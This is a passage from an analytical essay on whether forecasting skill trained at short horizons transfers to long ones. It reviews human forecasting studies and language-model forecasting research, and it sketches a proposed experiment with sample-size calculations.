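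The most likely explanation is that people ask easier questions about the distant future. Someone who gives a 1% chance of a city on Mars by 2030 will almost certainly get an excellent score, while a very good forecaster can do badly on a close election next month. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the later ones were generally more accurate on both sites. So accuracy on a given question falls as the horizon gets longer, but nobody knows how fast. niplav fitted curves to the PredictionBook data to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. One type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days.

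The biases also change with horizon. For PredictionBook's more active users, the best-fitting correction lowers a stated 70% to 64% for forecasts less than a year ahead, and to 49% for forecasts more than five years ahead, where a much smaller share of the predicted events happened. The exact figures deserve little weight because the long-range sample is small and its questions differ from the short-range ones. But a forecaster who had learned only the short-range correction would have been much too confident on the long-range forecasts.

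The best long-range record comes from questions that Tetlock put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers once the last of the 25 years had passed. They counted people as experts if they had worked or written on the subject. These are the Brier scores:

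| Subject | Horizon | Share of events that happened | Always forecasting that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
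| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The errors grow with the horizon, but partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five. A fairer test compares the forecasters' error with that of a benchmark that always forecasts the true share of events, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear experts' error was a third of the benchmark's at ten years and half at 25. Their five-year figures are weak evidence because only one change of status occurred in that time. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the benchmark's at five and ten years but nearly nine-tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage.

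Some people can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead, even when they spend only about a minute on each country. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that rarely change, and that change for reasons experts partly understand, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The gap between open and closed AI models changes much faster than the list of nuclear powers, so the official should probably expect accuracy to fall faster too.

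### Whether the best forecasters stay best

The most direct evidence comes from the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won. Most of its forecasts had horizons of one to six months. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the team's unpublished final-year report. The chart shows roughly how often people put more than 50% on the outcome that happened. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly at longer horizons, but the chart stops at about a year.

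Tetlock's long-range study extends the comparison to 25 years, with mixed results. On nuclear weapons, experts outperformed non-experts at every horizon. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. On borders, experts had no advantage at any horizon. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy seems to decline more slowly for forecasters who do better early on.

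The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. The study compares experts with non-experts, rather than comparing people who had good five-year records with those who had poor ones. Everyone also made the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts in one sitting, and the periods overlap. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 settled the 1997 forecasts for all three periods, so anyone who was right about Pakistan at five years was bound to look accurate at 25. The test of the experts' advantage treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, although the successes all come from three countries.

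Tetlock and colleagues also fit a curve to the errors and extend it. At 100 years, the nuclear experts would still beat a forecast of 50% for everything, while the border forecasters would do no better than that just after 50 years. But 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. Forecasting that no country's nuclear status would change had an error of only 0.12 at 25 years, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The curve also rests on observations at only three horizons, so the extrapolation adds little.

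### Whose long-term beliefs to trust

Even a real difference in skill may not help in choosing between long-term beliefs. In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts on proliferation gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one in that time, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave 29% and 30% for the next 50 years, and 40% and 42% for the next 100, so knowing which group had been more accurate would tell you almost nothing about the risk by 2097.

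The experts' better score also depends on how events turned out. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a larger attempt to connect short-term accuracy with long-term beliefs. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and try to persuade one another. Some questions would resolve within a few years, and others concerned the risk of extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

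Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

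The participants badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
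| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On climate technology, the superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. An overall accuracy score averages errors across fields, so two forecasters with the same score could differ greatly in how well they understand AI.

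The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

### What the null result means

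The tournament compared short-term accuracy with beliefs about 2100, so it can't show whether accurate short-term forecasters are also accurate about 2100. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%. Half of the skilled forecasters say 4% and half say 6%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so skill doesn't correlate with belief, yet the skilled forecasters' squared error is one-sixteenth of the unskilled forecasters'. A correlation wouldn't have shown that short-term accuracy carries over to 2100 either, because people who forecast next year well could all share the same mistake about 2100.

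The test could also have missed a real relationship, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly. Suppose skill and belief had a true correlation of 0.3, but luck accounted for 70% of the variation in measured accuracy. The expected correlation in the data would then be only

0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16.

With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to reach twice its standard error, so a study of this size would miss the relationship nearly half the time. Many of the 38 questions were also about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People could do well on these questions by expecting little change, so they are a poor test of whether someone would recognise an approaching catastrophe.

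People who disagree about 2100 may also agree about next year. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. As with the official and the adviser, similar short-range forecasts can't show which side is right about the long range.

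The AI benchmark results don't settle the matter, even though the experts did better on them and were also more worried about AI. All four results reflect the same surprise, that AI progressed faster than expected, and faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will cause a catastrophe. Forecasters with good records also disagree about AI. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects much more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did.

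Other questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. Their results will show whether the people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, which is much closer to what the official needs to know.

### The case for some transfer

Some good forecasting habits should help at any horizon. For example, a forecaster who starts from a base rate has a sensible first estimate for both next month and the next decade. Tetlock and colleagues add that in studies of short-range forecasting, the better forecasters weighed opposing arguments, updated well on new evidence and distinguished more degrees of uncertainty.

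Correctly converting a short-term risk into a long-term one is another habit that should carry over. Under the standard formula, a 20% risk in each five-year period becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. When the five-year forecast was at least 10%, most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their later forecasts too little. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula, which suggests that coherent reasoning and accuracy go together, but expertise made no significant difference in a test across all the forecasts.

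Understanding causes should also carry over when the causes are stable. Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions might reproduce most of what the nuclear experts did:

- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop?

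Two yeses followed by two noes mean high risk, whether the horizon is five years or 25. Border changes may have been harder to forecast because political science offers fewer durable principles about them. For open-weight AI models, the equivalent questions would be about causes such as willingness to publish. Forecasters who learn to ask these questions about next year could also use them for 2031, as long as the same causes still matter.

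### The case against

Someone who makes five-year forecasts can go through the cycle of forecasting, checking and improving only a few times in a career. Short-range questions may also teach habits that make long-range forecasts worse. Sempere's example is assuming that things will change more slowly than people think, which works well over weeks but may fail over decades.

Keeping score can reinforce this habit. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. No pandemic starts in about 82% of decades, and in those decades the forecaster who said 0% has the better record. Someone choosing between them based on a decade's record would therefore usually pick the one who ignored the risk.

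Changes of regime, in which new forces replace those that produced past results, are an even greater problem. The formula for adding up risk over time assumes that the risk stays constant. Tetlock and colleagues note that the best forecasters followed this formula more closely, so a sudden change could hurt them more. They suggest there may be a trade-off between doing well in short tournaments and doing well in long ones. Skill can also be less useful on a subject that is changing quickly. Open Philanthropy reviewed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found that, despite prize money, the community only narrowly beat chance and did worse than on the site's other numerical questions. The AI questions may have been harder.

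### How far this applies to a model

Developers can train a language model on thousands of resolved questions in a few days, far more than a person could practice on, and this helps with rare events. Among 5,000 independent questions with a 2% chance each, about 100 events will happen, so a model that always answered 0% would soon lose reward. But the training cutoff usually limits the questions to the past year or so. If no major change of regime occurs in that time, training on all 5,000 questions will reward the model for expecting old patterns to continue, and adding more questions from the same period won't correct this.

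The model already read about many past upheavals during pretraining, so it doesn't need forecasting questions to learn that they happen. But training on those questions could teach it to give upheavals too little weight.

Some human weaknesses may matter less for a model. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassment is distant enough. A model has no reputation to protect, though rewarding it for polish could have a similar effect, as with Requiem.

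Most of the human evidence is about choosing good forecasters rather than training them. People with good short-term records may also do well at longer range because they know more or reason better in general. If so, it would make sense to choose an adviser by short-term record, but practising short-term forecasts might still do little to improve an adviser's long-term judgment. Even at short range, selection seems to matter more than training. Tetlock and colleagues cite accuracy gains of 8–12% from training people and 25–40% from selecting superforecasters. Similarly, short-term scores could help a developer choose between two models even if training either model to raise its score didn't improve its forecasts about 2031.

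## Testing trained models on long horizons

The most direct way to test transfer is to train a model on short-horizon questions and then score it on long-horizon questions that have since resolved. A search in October 2026 found no study that did this, or that trained a model on the indicators of a strategic question and tested it on the outcome. Such studies may exist, but the evidence found so far comes from less direct tests.

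### Contradictions between long-range forecasts

Anyone can check whether a model's forecasts about 2031 contradict one another, even though the forecasts can't be scored yet. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that open-weight models will trail closed ones by six months or less at the end of 2031 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that they will trail by more than six months. Exactly one of these will turn out true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. A trader who sold a $1 contract on each outcome, priced at the model's probabilities, would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 whichever happened, for a guaranteed profit of $0.15.

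*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) introduced two measures of such contradictions. The arbitrage metric is based on the gain a trader could guarantee, which in this example is 0.023 in logarithmic score. The frequentist metric compares the size of the contradiction with the random variation expected from a noisy forecaster. Both metrics are zero if the forecasts are consistent.

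Chandak and colleagues ran ten such checks on their model, OpenForecaster, before and after its forecast training. The questions had resolution dates as late as 2028, and the model had no news articles to read. These are some of the changes in the average violation, where a negative figure is an improvement:

| Check | Requirement | Arbitrage | Frequentist |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| And | Two events together are no likelier than either alone | −75% | −42% |
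| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | −33% | −17% |
| Or | "At least one of two events" is no less likely than either | −12% | +28% |
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text claims much larger overall gains (44% and 19%). The 15% and 4% figures come from its appendix and match the averages of the ten checks listed there, so they seem safer to use.

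Negation is the simplest of the checks, and training made the model worse at it. This may be because most of the training questions asked for a name or a place, so the model had little practice judging an event against its opposite. Because of this weakness, the official could get a different forecast for 2031 by asking whether the gap will be wide instead of whether it will be narrow.

If a model's forecasts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. For example, if it assigns 55% and 60% to two outcomes that can't both happen, its two errors must add up to at least 15 percentage points. But consistent forecasts can also be wrong. The official's forecasts and the adviser's forecasts each obey the rules of probability, but the two disagree about how much publishing matters, so they can't both be right.

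Developers can remove a contradiction between forecasts without improving the model's knowledge. If a model gives a 60% chance of a wide gap and a 55% chance of a narrow one, the first forecast implies a 40% chance of a narrow gap. Averaging 40% and 55% gives 47.5% for a narrow gap, which leaves 52.5% for a wide one. Chandak and colleagues note that consistency correlates strongly with forecasting accuracy, but this could be because stronger models are better at both. In that case, making a model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

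### Calibration on other subjects

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), and MMLU-Pro (reasoning in many subjects). Forecast training improved the model's calibration on all three. The researchers suggest using the improved calibration to reduce invented answers, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a stated probability below 10%.

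So the model learned something more general than facts about recent news. But this only shows transfer to other subjects, not to longer horizons. The benchmark questions have fixed answers, so the model only has to judge how far to trust its own knowledge, whereas most of the uncertainty about 2031 comes from events that haven't happened yet. A model could learn how reliable its knowledge of chemistry is without learning how quickly forecasts about AI companies go out of date. Learning to be less confident in general might not be enough either, since the forecasts on PredictionBook needed a much larger correction at long horizons than at short ones.

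Forecasting skill can fail to transfer even when the horizon stays short. In another experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold and tested it on open-ended questions about the news of July 2025. On their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the model's score rose only from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions instead raised it to 0.086. The two training sets came from different sources, so question format may not fully explain the difference.

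### Long horizons in simulations and historical data

Simulations and old records let researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger used both in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) to study whether more capable models make better forecasts. They tested up to 29 general-purpose models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by score on Epoch AI's index. They didn't test models trained specifically to forecast.

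Their main source was Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build rival empires. AI players played each game. The researchers froze the game at one turn, described the situation in words, and asked the models about later turns at seven horizons. The questions covered each empire's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score. The researchers already had the answers, and no model could have read them during training.

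For each quantity, a model gave five percentiles. Its 90th percentile, for example, is the value that it expects the outcome to stay below nine times in ten. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz.

Here y is the outcome, and F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less. The term 1(z ≥ y) is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any value of z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all values of z, and a lower score is better.

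An example shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose 100 people catch measles in some week. The first forecaster had given a 70% chance of 100 cases and a 30% chance of 300. The second had given an 80% chance of 100 cases and a 20% chance of 10,000. On the question of whether there would be more than 200 cases, the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.04 compared with 0.09. The CRPS also counts how far off the wrong possibilities were:

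first forecaster: 0.3² × (300 − 100) = 18

second forecaster: 0.2² × (10,000 − 100) = 396.

By this measure the second forecaster did 22 times worse.

In the Freeciv games, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.67 at the shortest horizon, so more capable models forecast better. At the longest it was −0.42. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02, which leaves the size of the reversal very uncertain. Merrill and colleagues found negative correlations in several other kinds of data:

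| Data | Horizon | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Measles in the US, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in the US, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| Influenza in US regions | pooled | +0.14 (not significant) |

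The cause seems to be rapid growth followed by a break. In the simulated epidemics, cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission. The more capable models recognised the growth better and projected it further, so their 90th percentiles ended up far too high when it stopped. Their 10th percentiles hardly differed from those of weaker models. When the researchers replaced the exponential growth with a straight line but kept the sudden drop, the reversal disappeared. (The main text gives a correlation of +0.61 for this control, while an appendix describes it as null at every horizon. Neither is a reversal.)

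Larger models can forecast better at long horizons when a pattern continues. *Toto 2.0* (2026) tested specialised time-series models of five sizes on combinations of regular waves, at horizons of up to 8,192 steps. The smallest model, with 4 million parameters, lost the pattern beyond the length it had trained on, while the two largest, with 1 billion and 2.5 billion, followed it throughout. This ability would have made their forecasts worse if the waves had stopped.

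Merrill and colleagues found that Brier scores hid the reversal. They converted the game forecasts into yes-or-no ones by asking whether each quantity would exceed its median outcome. On these, the correlation was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for the CRPS on the same forecasts. Both figures exclude technologies and overall score, which rarely or never fall. They recommend scoring whole distributions, or using yes-or-no questions with very high thresholds. The thresholds might have to be extremely high, since on measles, more capable models still had better Brier scores when the threshold was the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes.

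Whether the more capable models were worse depends on what the forecasts are for. A few enormous misses can dominate an average CRPS. In forecasts of measles cases 16 weeks ahead, three Mistral models of middling capability had average errors of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok each exceeded 100,000. However, the more capable models came closer to having 90% of outcomes fall below their stated 90th percentile at the longest game horizon. Across all models, only 61% did.

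The official's question about a six-month gap has a single threshold, so this study gives no reason to prefer a weaker model for it. The danger is greater when the official needs an amount, such as the computing power that open developers will use in 2031. Computing power has grown exponentially, but that growth could stop being exponential. Training on yes-or-no questions with a Brier reward would do little to discourage estimates that are far too high.

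Telling the models what they were forecasting helped only sometimes. Giving the country and start date reversed the effect for COVID-19, but naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation could stabilise after a currency reform. It still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

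Merrill and colleagues compared the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, before and after they were trained as assistants, to separate the effects of size and training. Both greater size and assistant training increased the errors in forecasts of simulated epidemics 210 steps ahead. Assistant training multiplied the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Training on forecast outcomes might have a different effect, since the training tested here wasn't for forecasting.

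The study also can't show how often such failures happen in practice. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had ended in a break. The measles data are better evidence of frequency because they include every usable season before the vaccine. The games weren't selected for breaks either.

### Scores at different horizons

Real questions allow a similar comparison over shorter periods. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had models forecast prediction-market events at several times before they resolved. Some models beat the market price at longer lead times, but the market did better near resolution because traders took in new information faster. The models' advantage depended on how accurate the market was, and they could read its latest price before answering, so the result doesn't mean that they forecast better at longer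 range.

Chandak and colleagues split their test results by month, from May to August 2025. Scores gradually worsened, and OpenForecaster stayed ahead of the untrained model throughout. But for every question, the models could read articles published until a month before the recorded resolution date. The horizon therefore stayed at about a month, while the time since the model's training grew. The results suggest that forecast training remains useful for at least a few months, but they don't show whether it helps with longer horizons.

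Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, come closer to a test of horizon. Their models look up prices and news, then forecast a share's return over a period of one to 126 trading days, or up to about six months. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. One in the right direction scores up to 100, depending on how close its size is to the actual change. These are the scores on 396 test tasks:

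| Model | 1–10 trading days | 21–126 trading days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, without this training | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained models did somewhat worse at the longer horizons, while GLM-5.3 did better. The table can't show whether training on short horizons helps with long ones, because Guo and colleagues trained on all the horizons, and 1,832 of their 3,807 training tasks were in the longer group. It also can't show whether this training helped more at one horizon than the other, because they don't split the scores of the untrained 8- and 30-billion-parameter models by horizon.

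The comparison with GLM-5.3 is also a problem because that model came out in August 2026, after most of the test tasks had resolved, so it may have learned some of the outcomes during pretraining. Its score fell to 28.1 on the most recent tasks, which fits that explanation.

The tasks were also easier than ordinary stock forecasting. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time supported the share's later movement. When they included every candidate task from March to June 2026, the larger trained model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2. The smaller model's score fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the 28.3 scored by a simple rule based on recent price trends.

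### The theory of short training horizons

*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about training on one horizon and testing on another. It applies to models that predict a physical system one step ahead, then feed each prediction back in to predict the next step. A small error in one step can become large when the model repeats it. For example, if a quantity grows by 10% a month and a model learns 11%, its forecast is about 1% too high after one month but 72% too high after 60.

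The theorem compares two models. One trains to predict up to a short horizon t and the other up to a longer horizon T. The short-trained model does worse at T, and the long-trained model does slightly worse at t. In chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially at a rate λ, the ratio of the first disadvantage to the second grows roughly as

e^(λ(T − t)).

If small differences double every month, they grow by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 between a one-month and a six-month training horizon. In systems that repeat in regular cycles, this factor grows only in proportion to the gap between the horizons. So skill learned at long horizons carries over to short ones much better than the reverse.

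A second theorem explains why it isn't always best to train on the longest horizon. With a longer horizon, the error rises and falls more often as the model's parameters change, so training can easily get stuck on a poor solution. In experiments with simulated systems, weather simulations, sea temperatures and Amazon's share price, the best training horizon was longer than one step but usually different from the test horizon. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) found a similar but less consistent pattern. Some of its models improved at every test horizon when trained on four steps instead of one. Others got worse at predicting one step ahead and slightly better at predicting further ahead.

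The theorems assume that the system follows fixed rules without randomness, that the model can fully observe the system's state, and that the training data cover every relevant situation. World politics meets none of these conditions. The theorems also assume that the model already approximates the system well. A language model also doesn't have to forecast 2031 by chaining 60 monthly forecasts, so its errors needn't compound in the same way. We therefore can't use the theorems to predict how far a forecasting model's skill will carry over to longer horizons.

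Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues found an exception in models that already contain the correct equations and only need to learn the numbers in them. These models reach the same solution with a short training horizon as with a long one. By analogy, a language model that understood why developers publish their models' weights might need only short-term questions to refine its estimates. One that had learned only what usually happens within a month could be slightly wrong about the causes, and short-term questions would barely penalise the error.

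### A direct test of transfer

A developer could run a one-year version of the missing experiment now, starting from a model whose parameters were fixed before the earliest forecast date. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, would be suitable. The training questions would all have forecast dates on or after 1 May 2025 and resolve by 30 September 2025. Every version of the model would then forecast the same events as of 1 October 2025, with deadlines 30, 90, 180 and 365 days later, the last of which passed on 1 October 2026.

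The developer would compare five versions:

| Version | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Starting point |
| Recalibrated | None, but a simple formula fitted to the training questions adjusts its probabilities | Shows what better calibration alone achieves |
| Short-horizon | 7,000 questions with horizons of 7–30 days | The version under test |
| Shuffled | The same questions, with the answers shuffled within each subject and horizon | Shows the effect of learning only how often each kind of question resolves yes |
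| Longer-horizon | 7,000 questions with horizons of 90–150 days | Shows whether longer training questions work better |

Each trained version would need several training runs, because a single run can do well by luck. The main comparison, chosen in advance, would be between the short-horizon and recalibrated versions at 365 days. If the short-horizon version forecast better at 30 days but only equally well at 365, its advantage would have faded within a year. If it forecast worse at 365 days, short-horizon training would have harmed its long-range forecasts.

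The developer also needs to compare the trained model with a constant forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that always forecasting the overall frequency of yes can score well when most questions resolve the same way. If 28.5% of questions resolve yes, for example, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204. More events happen within a year than within a month, so the developer needs a separate constant for each deadline, estimated from similar questions asked a year earlier. The developer should also report ranking accuracy, which a simple recalibration can't improve.

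Leakage is a greater threat at longer horizons because far more articles that could reveal an answer are published in the full year after the forecast date than in a shorter period. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) combined four safeguards, including date filters on searches and a second model to detect leaks. An audit still flagged information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the search results that passed these safeguards. The developer should therefore give every version of the model the same articles from an archive that ends on 30 September 2025.

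The number of test questions depends on how large a gain the developer wants to detect. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Brier training improved the score by 0.021 at horizons of up to 90 days. Murphy found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in performance, so comparing two versions on the same questions removes much of the noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.23 within each version and a correlation of 0.62 between versions, the difference has a standard deviation of

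√[2 × 0.23² × (1 − 0.62)] ≈ 0.20.

An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level then requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20² / 0.02² ≈ 785

independent questions. Using different questions for each version would take about 2,100 per version.

But real questions overlap. If the set has five questions about each event, and their score differences have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 1,700. Better calibration may also account for more than half of the usual training gain, so the advantage over the recalibrated version could be only 0.01. Detecting that would take about 6,900 questions on nearly 1,400 events at the one-year deadline. Asking each question several times wouldn't reduce this number much, because repeated answers add no new outcomes.

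The same set-up could test training on indicators. The developer would collect several hundred one-year outcomes that matter for some decision and write about five indicators for each, all resolving before October 2025. One version of the model would train on those indicators, and another on unrelated questions with the same subjects, horizons and share of yes answers. The developer would then give both versions the indicators' results before they forecast the one-year outcomes. Otherwise, the first version could forecast better just because it had learned those results in training. Detecting a gain of 0.02 would again take about 785 independent outcomes, and so nearly 4,000 indicators.

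Even thousands of questions would share one year of history, which might contain no major break. Simulated games could help, because each one has its own history. A developer could train a model on the shortest horizon in some games and test it on the longest in others, using both the Brier score and the CRPS. Even if the model did well, its skill might not carry over from a game with fixed rules to real politics.

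A model whose training text ended in 2021 could extend the real-world test to about four years. After training on questions from the first nine months of 2022, it could forecast outcomes from October 2022 to October 2026. That is close to the official's horizon, but the model would be far weaker than the ones officials consult today.
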